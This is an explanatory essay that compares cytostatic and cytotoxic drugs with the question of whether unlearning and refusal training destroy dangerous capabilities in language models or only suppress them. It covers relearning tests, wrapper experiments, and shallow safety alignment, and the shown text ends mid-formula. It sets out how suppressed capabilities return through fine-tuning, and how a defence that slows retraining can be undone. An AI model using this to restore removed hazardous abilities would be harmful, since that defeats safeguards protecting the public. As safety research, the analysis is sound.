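# Cytostatic or cytotoxic: whether capabilities removed from AI models are destroyed or only suppressed

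## Drugs that halt cells, drugs that kill them, and the same question about AI models

A cytostatic drug stops cells from growing or dividing without killing them, while a cytotoxic drug kills them. Pharmacologists use these terms mainly for cancer drugs. Microbiologists make the same distinction between antibiotics, calling those that halt bacteria "bacteriostatic" and those that kill them "bactericidal". The distinction matters most when treatment ends, because cells that were only halted may start dividing again.

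A similar question comes up with AI models. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn many abilities from their training text, and some of these are dangerous, such as helping someone make a pathogen or break into a computer network. A developer can train the model to refuse such requests, run extra training meant to erase the knowledge, or keep the relevant text out of the training data. Each of these can make the ability disappear from the model's ordinary answers. The question is whether the ability is gone or whether a modest amount of further training would bring it back.

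Biologists have worked on their version of the problem for about a century. They have several tests and have learned, sometimes slowly, how each can mislead.

### One drug of each kind

Cisplatin, a platinum compound used against cancers of the testis, ovary and lung, is a standard example of a cytotoxic drug. It binds to DNA and links parts of the molecule together, so the cell can no longer copy it properly. A cell that fails to repair the damage usually destroys itself through apoptosis, the orderly process by which the body disposes of faulty cells.

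Rapamycin (sirolimus) and its chemical relatives, such as everolimus, are cytostatic. They block mTOR, a protein that regulates cell growth, cell division and the formation of blood vessels. Doctors use them to treat tuberous sclerosis complex, a genetic disease in which mTOR stays switched on and benign tumours grow in the kidneys and other organs. In *Assessing the outcomes of everolimus on renal angiomyolipoma*, Cai, Guo and colleagues (2018) gave everolimus to 18 patients with the disease for a year, then stopped the drug and kept scanning them for another year. By the end of treatment, the kidney tumours had shrunk to an average of 41% of their starting volume. Six months after the last dose they were back to 61%, and after a year to 78%.

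That trial was small and had no comparison group, but the follow-up of a larger one had similar results. *Angiomyolipoma rebound tumor growth after discontinuation of everolimus* (Bissler, Nonomura and colleagues, 2018) reports scans from 16 patients who had stopped taking the drug, 12 of whom had tumour growth. Only seven patients had a scan at 48 weeks. Their tumours had grown by a median of 53% since the end of treatment, though all were still smaller than before it began. *mTOR Inhibitors in Tuberous Sclerosis Complex* describes a similar pattern in a 25-patient trial of rapamycin itself, where tumour volume was 53% of its starting value after 12 months of treatment and 86% at 24 months.

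A drug that only halts cells can still shrink a tumour by more than half, because a scan measures volume. Blocking mTOR makes cells smaller and reduces their blood supply, and cells that die naturally are not replaced. Regrowth shows only that some living cells remained. A tumour could also grow back after a cytotoxic drug killed nine in ten of its cells.

Few drugs are purely cytostatic or purely cytotoxic. Anttila, Shubin and colleagues note in *Contrasting the impact of cytotoxic and cytostatic drug therapies on tumour progression* (2019) that cytotoxic compounds may only halt cells at low doses, and that cytostatic drugs often kill cells that were not already at rest. The gap between the dose that halts cells and the dose that kills them varies enormously from drug to drug. In *Differential effects of staurosporine analogues on cell cycle, growth and viability* (1996), Courage, Snowden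 and Gescher tested staurosporine, a compound that blocks many of the enzymes that pass growth signals through a cell, and four of its relatives on human lung cancer cells. The concentration of staurosporine that killed the cells was about 15,000 times the one that halved their growth. For one of the relatives, they estimated a gap of only about fourfold, which leaves a doctor very little room to halt cells without killing them.

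A higher dose does not always kill more cells. *Multiplexed and reproducible high content screening of live and fixed cells* (Mills, Subramanian and colleagues, 2022) tested 67 drugs on 58 breast cancer cell lines. For some drugs, a higher dose changed only the share of cells that stopped dividing. For others, it changed how many died, or both. The effect can also depend on time. In *Amixicile, a novel strategy for targeting oral anaerobic pathogens*, mouth bacteria exposed to the antibiotic amixicile were fewer than in untreated samples after two hours but still alive, and by 24 hours many were dead. "Cytostatic" therefore describes a drug's effect on a certain kind of cell, at a certain dose, over a certain time.

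### What a cell count leaves out

A population of cells grows at the rate at which its cells divide minus the rate at which they die, and counting the cells measures only this difference. Anttila and colleagues built a mathematical model of a tumour around this point. In their example, each cell divides at a rate of 1.0 per unit of time and dies at a rate of 0.6, so the tumour grows at 0.4. A cytostatic drug that lowers the division rate by 0.2 reduces growth to 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. A cytotoxic drug that raises the death rate by 0.2 reduces it to 1.0 − 0.8 = 0.2, so the cell counts follow the same curve under either drug.

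The two tumours still differ. In the model, the probability that a new colony founded by a single cell dies out by chance is the death rate divided by the division rate. This is 75% under the cytostatic drug and 80% under the cytotoxic one, so the cytotoxic drug is better at stopping new colonies from becoming established. But cells under the cytotoxic drug also divide more often, and each division can produce a mutation that makes the cancer worse. Which drug is preferable depends on which danger is greater, and the growth curve doesn't show that.

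The usual laboratory measure of a drug's effect is also distorted by how fast the cells divide. Researchers grow cells for about three days with and without the drug, then divide the treated count by the untreated count. *GRcalculator*, which describes an online tool for analysing such data, calls the ratio's dependence on division rate a fundamental flaw. Suppose a drug stops every cell from dividing without killing any. If untreated cells double four times in three days, the treated dish ends with one-sixteenth as many cells as the untreated one. If they double only once, it ends with half as many, so the same drug appears much weaker. According to *Quantification of sensitivity and resistance of breast cancer cell lines*, changes in division rate alone can shift the measured potency of one drug on one cell line 100-fold or more.

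The growth-rate (GR) value corrects for this. It compares how many times the treated cells doubled with how many times the untreated cells doubled:

$$GR = 2^{\,\log_2(x/x_0)\;/\;\log_2(x_{control}/x_0)} - 1$$

Here $x_0$ is the number of cells at the start, and $x$ and $x_{control}$ are the numbers at the end in the treated and untreated dishes. Suppose both dishes start with 1,000 cells and the untreated one doubles twice, to 4,000.

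| Treated cells at the end | Doublings (control: 2) | GR |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1 | $2^{1/2} - 1 = 0.41$ |
| 1,000 | 0 | $2^{0} - 1 = 0$ |
| 500 | −1 | $2^{-1/2} - 1 = -0.29$ |

The GR value plus one is the factor by which the treated population multiplies in the time the untreated population takes to double. A drug with no effect gives a factor of 2, so its GR value is 1. *Gedatolisib shows superior potency and efficacy versus single-node PI3K/AKT/mTOR inhibitors*, a study of a breast cancer drug, writes the same formula with growth rates instead of counts and gives the usual interpretation. Values between 0 and 1 mean slowed growth, 0 means complete cytostasis, and values below 0 mean a cytotoxic effect.

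The formula does correct for growth speed. *A Classifier for Patient-Derived Colorectal Tumoroid Drug Sensitivity* covers 16 samples of bowel tumours grown in the laboratory. The eight slow-growing samples looked less sensitive to drugs than the eight fast-growing ones by the ordinary measure, but most of that difference disappeared with GR values.

A GR of zero does not show that the cells have stopped dividing, though it is usually read that way. A dish that starts and ends with 1,000 cells may hold the same 1,000 cells, all arrested, or it may have lost 600 cells and gained 600 new ones. Gil-Gil and Berryhill (2025), in *Reply to Spellberg et al., "Static vs cidal"*, report that at the concentration where an antibiotic seems only to halt a bacterial population, none of the bacteria have stopped dividing, and they die as fast as they divide. Similarly, a GR of −0.29 shows only that deaths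 outnumbered births, and a GR of 0.41 can occur even when many cells die.

Counting the cells more often does not by itself show whether a drug halts them or kills them. Juarez, Lau and colleagues (2016), in *Quantifying differences in cell line population dynamics using CellPD*, wrote a program that estimates birth and death rates from counts over several days. With only the total number of cells at each time, and not the number alive, the program leaves out every model with a death rate. To tell halting from killing, researchers have to look at the cells themselves or take the drug away.

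### Tests that separate halting from killing

The quickest way to test whether a cell is dead is to stain it with a dye such as trypan blue or propidium iodide, which can enter only if the cell's membrane has failed. Forgie, Prakash and colleagues (2024), in *Vitality, viability, long-term clonogenic survival, cytotoxicity, cytostasis and lethality*, take that failure as the line between dying and dead, so a cell in the early steps of apoptosis still counts as living. They also warn against a popular substitute, assays that measure the metabolism of a dish of cells through enzyme activity or the supply of ATP, the molecule that carries energy within the cell. A weak signal from these assays can mean either that many cells have died or that all of them are alive but metabolising slowly.

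(Forgie and colleagues would like to tidy the vocabulary too. They recommend "cytotoxicity" as the general term for any harm to a cell, with "cytostasis" and "lethality" as its two kinds. Most of the literature on drug response still opposes cytotoxic to cytostatic.)

Mills and colleagues combined a dead-cell dye with a chemical label that cells take up only while they copy their DNA. Together, these let a researcher classify each cell as dead, preparing to divide, or alive but idle. Dying cells cling less firmly to the dish, so the washing steps of an ordinary protocol rinse some of them away before anyone counts them. Mills and colleagues replaced washing with a series of increasingly dense liquids, each of which sinks and gently displaces the one before. Their method and a standard protocol disagreed most for drugs and cell lines with heavy killing, so the standard protocol was least reliable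 where researchers most needed a count of dead cells.

A stain shows which cells are dead when it is applied, but not what the living ones can still do. The simplest way to find out is to wash the drug out and wait. Courage and colleagues kept lung cancer cells in staurosporine or one of its relatives for one day, washed them, and let them grow for three days without the drug. Other cells stayed in the drug for all four days. With all five compounds, the washed cells grew more than those that stayed in the drug but did not fully catch up with untreated cells, so a weak inhibition remained after the drug was removed. An earlier group had reported that one of the compounds, UCN-01, irreversibly blocked growth in a line of breast cancer cells. Courage and colleagues repeated the experiment in that line and again found much less inhibition once the drug was gone. The counterpart for AI models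 is the relearning test, in which researchers train a treated model further and measure how quickly the missing capability returns.

The colony-forming, or clonogenic, assay is more demanding because it tests whether cells can keep dividing. Researchers spread the cells so thinly that each one sits alone, then give them nutrients. A cell that can divide repeatedly produces a visible colony, while one that can't produces a small cluster or nothing. The surviving fraction is the number of colonies divided by the number of cells sown. In the common version the drug stays in the dish throughout, so a missing colony may mean only that the drug was still at work. Forgie and colleagues argue for a stricter version, in which researchers treat the cells, remove the drug, and sow the cells still alive in clean medium, so that any shortfall in colonies reflects lasting damage. They add that a drug can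 end cells' ability to reproduce even if it looks harmless when judged by its effect on metabolism or membranes over a day or two.

Microbiologists use a numerical rule to make the same distinction. The minimum inhibitory concentration (MIC) of an antibiotic is the lowest concentration that prevents visible growth. Broth that looks clear can still contain live bacteria, so microbiologists move samples onto plates without the drug and count the colonies that appear. The minimum bactericidal concentration (MBC) is the lowest concentration that kills at least 99.9% of the original bacteria within 24 hours. By convention, a drug is bactericidal if its MBC is at most four times its MIC, and bacteriostatic if the ratio is higher (Ishak, Mazonakis and colleagues, 2024, *Bactericidal versus bacteriostatic antibacterials*).

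If a drug's MIC is 1 milligram per litre, an MBC of 4 makes it bactericidal and an MBC of 8 makes it bacteriostatic. Laboratories usually test concentrations in doubling steps, so a single step separates the two labels. An antibiotic that kills 99% of the bacteria at four times its MIC is still labelled bacteriostatic, because the threshold is 99.9%. Ishak and colleagues also object that laboratories run the test differently, that the result holds for one strain of bacteria over one fixed period, and that a glass tube has no immune system. The cut-off is a convention for comparing drugs under set conditions and does not show how a drug works.

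### Sterile cells, dormant cells and slow deaths

The tests can give conflicting results, for example when a cell is alive but can no longer reproduce. Its membrane is intact and its metabolism still runs, so a dead-cell dye doesn't stain it, but the colony assay counts it the same as a dead cell. Forgie and colleagues classify the loss of reproductive capacity as cytostasis because nothing has died. For a patient with a tumour, the practical result is closer to that of killing the cell, since a cell that will never divide again cannot rebuild the tumour. Knowing whether the cell is alive therefore doesn't settle whether the tumour can come back.

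Conversely, a cell can survive a killing drug by lying dormant. *Acquired Bacterial Resistance to Antibiotics and Resistance Genes* recounts that in the 1940s the bacteriologists Hobby and Bigger noticed a small fraction of bacteria surviving doses of penicillin that killed the rest. The survivors had not become resistant, since they were sensitive to the same dose once regrown in fresh medium. The likely explanation was that penicillin kills only growing cells, and that these had stopped growing before the drug could harm them. Biologists now call such cells persisters and have found them in patients as well as in flasks. In *Prolonged bacterial lag time results in small colony variants*, Vulin, Leimer and colleagues (2018) studied *Staphylococcus aureus* from infections and found persisters that formed unusually small colonies. These cells took so long to start growing that a researcher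 who checked the plates too early would count them as dead.

The colony test can also miss other living bacteria entirely. *Pseudomonas fluorescens Cells' Recovery after Exposure to BAC and DBNPA Biocides*, a study of industrial disinfectants, lists a second kind of dormancy besides persistence, called "viable but non-culturable", in which cells are alive but form no colonies on the plates where bacteria of their kind normally grow. The study also notes that bacteria can repair themselves if the disinfectant is removed in time, and that researchers using different methods reach different conclusions about which cells are dead. Baquero, Rodríguez-Beltrán and Levin (2023), in *Bacteriostatic cells instead of bacteriostatic antibiotics?*, trace the mature concept of bacteriostasis to John Churchman, who noted as early as 1923 that bacteria exposed to certain dyes "and seemingly killed may subsequently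 revive".

Baquero and colleagues generalize from cases like these, proposing that stasis is a state of the cell that many kinds of stress can cause, not a property of the drug. They cite antibiotics that affect species differently. Linezolid halts staphylococci but rapidly kills streptococci. Chloramphenicol kills the bacteria behind many cases of meningitis but only halts *E. coli* and its relatives. Their paper is an opinion piece and the mechanism is a hypothesis, but the differences between species are well documented and hard to reconcile with a fixed label for each drug.

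A drug that at first only halts cells can later kill them. In *A mathematical model separates quantitatively the cytostatic and cytotoxic effects*, Hinow, Wang and colleagues (2007) gave lapatinib, which blocks the growth signal from a receptor called HER2, to breast cells engineered to make too much of that receptor. For five days lapatinib acted as a cytostatic drug. The cells moved more slowly through the cycle of growth and division, and a stain for apoptosis was negative. Between day 5 and day 6 the number of cells fell and the stain turned positive. Untreated cells showed no deaths, so slower division could not explain the fall, and the team had to add a death rate to their model that began after 120 hours. They suggest that cells held back for too long become prone to apoptosis while the drug is present. If the experiment had stopped on day 4, lapatinib would have seemed purely cytostatic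 at these doses.

### Whether killing works better in patients

Doctors long assumed that bactericidal antibiotics, which kill bacteria, must treat serious infections better than bacteriostatic ones, which only stop bacteria from growing. *Busting the Myth of "Static vs Cidal"* (Wald-Dickler, Holtom and Spellberg, 2018) reviewed all the randomised trials since 1985 that the search found comparing the two kinds. Of these 56 trials, 49 found no detectable difference, six favoured the bacteriostatic drug, and one favoured the bactericidal drug, a result the paper attributes to too low a dose of the bacteriostatic drug.

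Spellberg, Wald-Dickler and colleagues (2025), in *Static vs. cidal*, added four later trials and got 53, six and one. They called the distinction a myth and asked journals to drop it, pointing out that every marketed antibiotic classed as bacteriostatic kills bacteria. Gil-Gil and Berryhill, whose work had provoked the letter, agreed about the science but replied that banning words still in every microbiology textbook was neither possible nor useful. Datta (2025), in *Is static or cidal antibiotic falsifiable?*, objected that the two classes do behave differently in the laboratory and that no number of trials justifies saying there is no difference in people. Spellberg, Wald-Dickler and colleagues (2025) answered in *Reply to Datta, "Is static or cidal antibiotic falsifiable?"* that laboratory differences that predict nothing about patients don't matter clinically, and that the burden of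 proof is now on anyone who thinks they do.

The critics have the much stronger case on the clinical question, with two reservations. Finding no significant difference between two drugs does not show that they are equally effective, particularly in a small trial. And in all six trials that favoured the halting drug, that drug was linezolid, so the results may be due more to linezolid itself than to halting bacterial growth. Ishak and colleagues, who also looked at non-randomised studies, reach a similar but more cautious conclusion. Linezolid and tigecycline, both bacteriostatic, performed about as well as bactericidal drugs in pneumonia and in infections of the abdomen and skin, but most of the review's evidence is observational, and there are exceptions. Omadacycline, another bacteriostatic drug, matched a bactericidal drug against pneumonia overall but produced lower rates of early improvement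 in patients with bacteria in their bloodstream.

Stopping bacteria from multiplying is usually enough, partly because the patient's immune system then clears them away. A finished AI model has no equivalent process to remove a capability that training has suppressed, so the reassuring result from the antibiotic trials does not apply to AI models.

### What training changes in a language model

A language model is a mathematical function with billions, or in the largest models trillions, of adjustable numbers called weights. The weights determine what the model does. The model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for each token that could come next. To write a sentence, a program repeatedly runs the model, picks a token, and adds it to the text.

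Developers set the weights by training. In the first stage, pretraining, the training program runs the model over a huge amount of text, compares its predictions with the token that follows, and adjusts every weight slightly to make that token more probable. The loss measures the model's error. For a single token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, which is 0.69 for a probability of one-half and 4.6 for one in a hundred. The model learns grammar, chemistry and programming this way because each helps it predict text. Knowledge of each subject is usually spread across many weights rather than stored in a separate part that someone could delete.

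Fine-tuning is further training of a model on a smaller dataset. Developers use it to make a model follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. Unlearning is training meant to remove chosen knowledge or skills while keeping the rest. Both change the weights that pretraining set.

Who can change the weights next depends on how the developer releases the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model and train it further. A closed model's weights stay on the developer's computers, and users only send text and receive answers, although some developers also sell fine-tuning that they supervise.

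Behaviour is what a model does by default, and a capability is what it can do when someone trains or prompts it to show it. A model that declines every question about explosives has changed its behaviour, but its refusals alone are no evidence of what chemistry remains in the weights. The same is true of wrong answers to such questions after unlearning. A low score, like a GR of zero, is what one would see whether the capability had been destroyed or only suppressed.

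## What would count as destroying a capability in a model

To tell whether a capability was destroyed or only suppressed, researchers need a definition of removal that does not depend on the model's answers. They have a strict definition for single facts, but it does not apply to skills such as programming or reading Korean. For skills, they compare the treated model with one that never had the skill.

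### Removing a fact

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, ask whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. (The answer is 1948.) Imagine that history had gone the other way, that every textbook gave 1949, and that a developer trained a model on those textbooks and then ran the same unlearning procedure on it. If the procedure really removes the fact, the final weights should not differ predictably from the ones we would get in our own world. Chance plays a part in training, so the two sets of weights won't be identical, but the date should have nothing to do with the difference. In symbols:

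$$I(U(\theta);\, Y) = 0$$

$Y$ is the correct answer, 1948 or 1949. $\theta$ is the model's weights after training, which depend on $Y$ because the training text does. $U$ is the unlearning procedure, so $U(\theta)$ is the weights after unlearning. $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If both years are equally likely beforehand, the answer contains one bit of information, so $I$ is between 0 and 1. If $I$ is 0, someone who could study every weight for as long as they liked would name the year no more reliably than by tossing a coin. If they could get it right 90% of the time, the weights would still hold at least 0.53 bits of information about the year.

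Few models would pass this test. Even a model that reliably gives the wrong year would fail, because its answer changes from 1949 in our world to 1948 in the imagined one, so anyone who knew how the developer had trained it could work out the correct year.

The definition applies only to facts that nobody could guess. For example, a model with a rough idea of what the WHO is can rule out a founding date a million years ago without any text that gives the date. Nobody can calculate $I$ for a real model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it by retraining an unlearned model on some of the removed facts and testing it on others. This works only if the facts are independent of one another. Practice at one programming exercise helps with the next, so the method does not cover skills like programming, as Deeb and Roger acknowledge.

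### Removing a skill

The standard for judging whether a skill has been destroyed is a never-taught model, which has the same design and the same training data except for the part that teaches the skill. The idea comes from privacy law. When someone asks a company to delete their data, the cleanest response is to retrain the model without it.

Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, argue that this privacy standard is too weak for skills. Suppose a developer wants a model to lose its Korean and collects a thousand Korean articles as the forget set, out of millions in the training data. A model trained without those thousand articles would still read Korean perfectly well. Triantafillou and colleagues call the removal of just those articles' influence "untraining", and keep "unlearning" for the removal of the whole skill:

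$$U(A(D),\, S,\, D) \;\approx\; A(D \setminus S^{\text{full}})$$

$D$ is the training data and $A$ the training procedure, so $A(D)$ is the original model. $S$ is the forget set of a thousand articles, and $S^{\text{full}}$ is every example of Korean in the data. The left side is the model after unlearning, the right side is a model that never trained on any Korean, and the sign between them means "indistinguishable from". Since two training runs never produce the same weights, the formula compares the range of models that each side could produce.

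Matching the outputs of a model that never learned a capability does not show that the capability has been destroyed. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained one small language model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and another on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model on text in both languages until their outputs almost matched. When they fine-tuned both models on Korean, the bilingual model learned it much faster. A third model, trained from random weights to imitate the English-only model, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did. The bilingual model's advantage must therefore have come from what its earlier training had left in the weights.

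A model that was never taught a skill may still have much of it. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, trained chess models only on games in which no king was ever in check. They then gave the models new games up to the first check and looked at how the models ranked the legal replies. The top choice matched the player's move in 65–68% of games, compared with 68–71% for models with ordinary training. The never-taught models were worse at telling which moves were legal, but they had learned much of the skill from the rest of chess. A perfect unlearning method would leave a model as good at answering checks as these models were, so that remaining ability would not be a failure of the method.

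The standard also has practical limits. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, a 2026 survey of unlearning methods, describes retraining without the forget set as computationally infeasible for large modern models, which is why most direct comparisons use small ones. Some abilities are also too general to trace to particular training examples. Triantafillou and colleagues give edge detection in images as an example and exclude such abilities from their definition.

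### The relearning ratio

Researchers can't usefully compare two sets of weights number by number, but they can compare how quickly two models learn. The relearning ratio does this with the amount of target data each one needs:

$$\text{relearning ratio} = \frac{\text{target data the treated model needs to regain the capability}}{\text{target data a never-taught model needs to gain it}}$$

Both models have to reach the same level of performance. Researchers should set that level in advance, because a model may recover most of a skill quickly and the rest slowly. The numbers in this table are invented.

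| Model | Target data needed (tokens) | Relearning ratio | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never taught | 100 million | 1 | Control |
| A | 5 million | 0.05 | Suppressed |
| B | 95 million | 0.95 | Indistinguishable from never taught |
| C | 400 million | 4 | Actively obstructed |

Model A regains the skill with a twentieth of the data, so most of what it learned must still be there in some form. Actual ratios in the chess experiments were between 0.05 and 0.2, meaning that never-taught models needed 5–20 times as many tokens as models that had lost the skill.

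On this evidence, model B's capability counts as destroyed. Its ratio is slightly below 1, but training runs vary. If a second never-taught model needed 93 million tokens, that variation could explain the gap between B and the control. A careful study would therefore train several models of each kind.

A model with no trace of the skill should learn it about as fast as a never-taught one. Model C's ratio of 4 therefore suggests that the treatment has damaged the model's ability to learn or made its weights hard to train. Either could happen with the old skill still largely intact, so the ratio doesn't show that model C was cleaned more thoroughly than model B.

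The ratio alone is not enough to judge the danger, because it leaves out how much data relearning takes. Suppose a never-taught model needs only 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel. A treated model with a ratio of 1 would have lost the skill completely, yet almost anyone could teach it again in an afternoon. If the never-taught model needs 100 billion tokens, someone retraining a treated model with a ratio of 0.05 would still have to find and pay for 5 billion. The amount of data needed also changes over time. Marosi and Antal found that the better a model became at everything else, the less data it needed to pick up a withheld skill. So even if a developer got a ratio of 1 with every new model, the capability could take less data to add each year.

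### Two ways a relearning test can mislead

A test can re-teach a model the knowledge it seems to uncover. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found this problem in some widely used tests. Training a never-taught model on the same data guards against the error. If that model improves as fast as the treated one, the improvement came from the data and not from knowledge the treated model had kept. Deeb and Roger mainly criticized earlier relearning tests for lacking a reliable baseline of this kind.

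Where a never-taught model would cost too much, it may help to measure how much information the fine-tuning puts into the weights. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a way to do this. They take the model's loss on each training example just before it learns from that example, subtract the average loss of the finished model on new examples, and add up the differences:

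$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left[\,\ell(\theta_{i-1};\, x_i, y_i) - L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)\,\right]$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss on question $x_i$ with answer $y_i$, $\theta_{i-1}$ are the weights before that example, and $\theta^*$ are the final weights. Take two invented models that both start by guessing on four-option questions, a loss of 2 bits per question, and both finish at 0.2 bits. The first reaches 0.2 bits after five questions, for a total of 5 × (2 − 0.2) = 9 bits. The second improves slowly over a thousand questions with an average loss of 1.1 bits, for a total of 1,000 × (1.1 − 0.2) = 900 bits. Nine bits are far too few to teach a broad skill, so the first model probably had it already. Donoway and colleagues support the measure with proofs and toy models, but they warn that a quick early gain may only mean that the model has learned the format of the answers.

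A suppressed capability can also look destroyed because the weights train slowly. Many different sets of weights can compute the same function. For example, a model that multiplies its input by $a$ and then by $b$ multiplies it by 6 in total whether $a = 2$ and $b = 3$ or $a = 600$ and $b = 0.01$. But raising $b$ by 0.01 changes the total from 6 to 6.02 in the first version and to 12 in the second. Training has to take much smaller steps in the second version, although the two models start out behaving identically.

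Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, built a defence for full-sized models on this principle. The defence slows a model's further training without changing its outputs. They also proved that someone who understands the defence can restore the original training speed by making the model somewhat larger.

Slow relearning may also depend on the choice of optimiser, the rule that turns errors into changes in the weights. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) describes a method designed to slow relearning. On an image generator, the method worked less well against Adam, one of the most common optimisers, than against the simpler optimiser its theory assumed. To guard against this, Lee and colleagues run each relearning test at several learning rates, which set the size of the training steps,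 and count the fastest recovery. The never-taught model should be tested the same way, or the ratio will be biased.

A model can meet the definition for facts and still learn the harmful behaviour quickly. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) constructs models whose weights have no statistical connection to the harmful data, and one of them learns the harmful behaviour in a single training step. A model with no information about a particular dataset may still have related knowledge, and its weights may be easy to change. The paper also argues that the resistance to tampering O'Brien and colleagues had credited to data filtering is explained by weights that train slowly.

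### Where the comparison with cells breaks down

A capability comes in degrees, and it may survive for easy questions but not hard ones, or in one language but not another. Its survival can't be measured the way a biologist measures cell survival, by sowing a thousand cells and counting the colonies. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu et al., 2025) makes a related point about privacy law, which treats deletion as all or nothing even though deletion from a model is a matter of degree. Any line between "suppressed" and "destroyed" is partly a convention, like the 99.9% threshold for antibiotics.

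The other, more important difference is that a model can rebuild a lost skill from other knowledge. Barez and colleagues warn that a model which has unlearned particular routes for making a chemical may work them out again from the ordinary chemistry it kept. The chess models that had never trained on a check did something similar. When a capability returns, researchers therefore have to test whether it came back faster than it would have in a model that started without it. The colony test needs no such control. A dish with no living cells will never grow a colony unless someone adds new ones, so any regrowth proves that some cells survived.

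### Whether suppression is enough

Deeb and Roger acknowledge that safety may not require removing information, since making it hard to reach may be enough. The case for suppression alone is strongest for closed models, because their users cannot run the further training that would restore a suppressed capability. The developer can also put filters around the model to check requests and answers, which Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) count as a separate layer of control in *Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment*. Destroying knowledge of chemistry or computer security to stop attackers also makes the model less useful to students, doctors and defenders.

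This argument is reasonable, but it depends on every route to the capability staying closed. Users can try jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. Deeb and Roger note that developers have tended to overestimate how well their models resist them. Some developers also sell fine-tuning, and anyone who stole the weights could train them without restriction. Siddiqui and colleagues think no single layer of defense is enough and recommend combining several.

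For open-weight models the argument mostly fails, because the filters are separate programs and anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without them. Rosati and colleagues also state that no known method definitively prevents further training. Slowing that training may still be worthwhile, because it makes people who fine-tune the model for innocent purposes less likely to remove its safeguards by accident. Against a determined person, the developer needs a relearning ratio close to 1 under the fastest relearning method available, and the skill must be expensive to teach from scratch. Even then, destroying the skill doesn't protect against a group that can afford to train its own capable model.

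## Safety fine-tuning: what refusal training leaves in place

Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests. In its simplest form, supervised fine-tuning, the developer pairs such requests with written refusals, and the training program lowers the model's loss on each refusal:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(r_t \mid x,\, r_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the request, $r_t$ is the $t$-th token of the refusal, $r_{<t}$ is the part of the refusal before it, and $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives that token. The loss depends only on the probability of the refusal's text, so two models that refuse with the same probability get the same loss, even if one could have answered the request and the other couldn't.

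Developers usually add reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The model writes its own answers, a second model trained on human judgements scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Once the model refuses almost every harmful request, it hardly ever writes a harmful answer for the second model to penalise, so training stops pushing it to change. Siddiqui and colleagues conclude that RLHF at best suppresses unwanted behaviour without removing it.

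### The wrapper experiments

Fine-tuning might erase a capability as a side effect even when its objective doesn't require erasure. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* by building small models whose skills they knew in advance. They wrote some as programs and compiled them into weights, and trained others on strings from an artificial grammar.

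In the main experiment, a model learned during pretraining to count how often the letters a, b or c occur in a string. Jain and colleagues then fine-tuned it to count only b. In some versions of the fine-tuning data, b always occurred one more time than a, so the model could give the right answer by counting a as before and adding one. Jain and colleagues call a small addition like this on top of an old skill a "wrapper".

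The fine-tuned model no longer reported the number of a's, but it retained the ability to count them. After fine-tuning at a low learning rate, deleting just 5 to 15 neurons, the network's small units, restored its counting of a's and damaged its counting of b's. A probe, a simple classifier trained to read a network's internal activity, could still recover the number of a's from the model's middle layers.

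Jain and colleagues also trained the models to count a again. Models that had often counted b in pretraining recovered the skill in 100 to 1,000 training steps, and those that had rarely counted b needed about 3,000. A control model that had learned to count b but not a needed 4,500, so the relearning ratios are 0.02–0.22 and 0.67, respectively. Wrappers formed mainly in the models that had rarely counted b, so relearning a skill under a wrapper saved fewer steps. Fine-tuning could also alter the old skill itself, which in the compiled models required a higher learning rate and data that did not allow the add-one shortcut.

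In a more realistic test, Jain and colleagues took language models trained on simple children's stories and fine-tuned them to stop writing plot twists, using three methods at two learning rates. They then trained the models to write twists again. The control was a model that had not been trained on any stories with twists. The table gives the share of generated stories that contained a twist.

| Model | Start | 30 steps | 300 steps | 3,000 steps |
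|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six fine-tuned models | 12–69% | 44–88% | 50–81% | 75–94% |
| The two that started at 12% | 12% | 44%, 56% | 81%, 69% | 81%, 75% |
| Never taught | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

The middle row is the fairest comparison, because its two models had stopped writing twists as completely as the control. They were well ahead of the control at 300 steps but no longer ahead by 3,000. Nearly every percentage is a multiple of one-sixteenth, which suggests that each was calculated from a small number of stories.

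Later studies found something similar in the refusals of full-sized chat models. They also corrected one part of the account by showing that fine-tuning does damage the underlying skill if it continues long enough.

### A change in the first few words

The probability that a model gives a harmful answer $h$ to a request $x$ is a product:

$$\pi(h \mid x) = \pi(h_1 \mid x)\,\times\,\pi(h_{>1} \mid x,\, h_1)$$

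The probability of a harmful answer is the probability of its opening token times the probability of the rest once the answer has begun. Suppose these are 0.5 and 0.8, so the harmful answer has a probability of 0.4. If training cuts the first to 0.001 and doesn't change the second, the answer's probability falls to 0.0008. The model now looks safe, although its ability to continue the answer hasn't changed.

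Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, show that safety training mostly takes this shortcut. They compared chat models with the base models they came from, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

$$D_{KL} = \sum_v p(v)\,\ln\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

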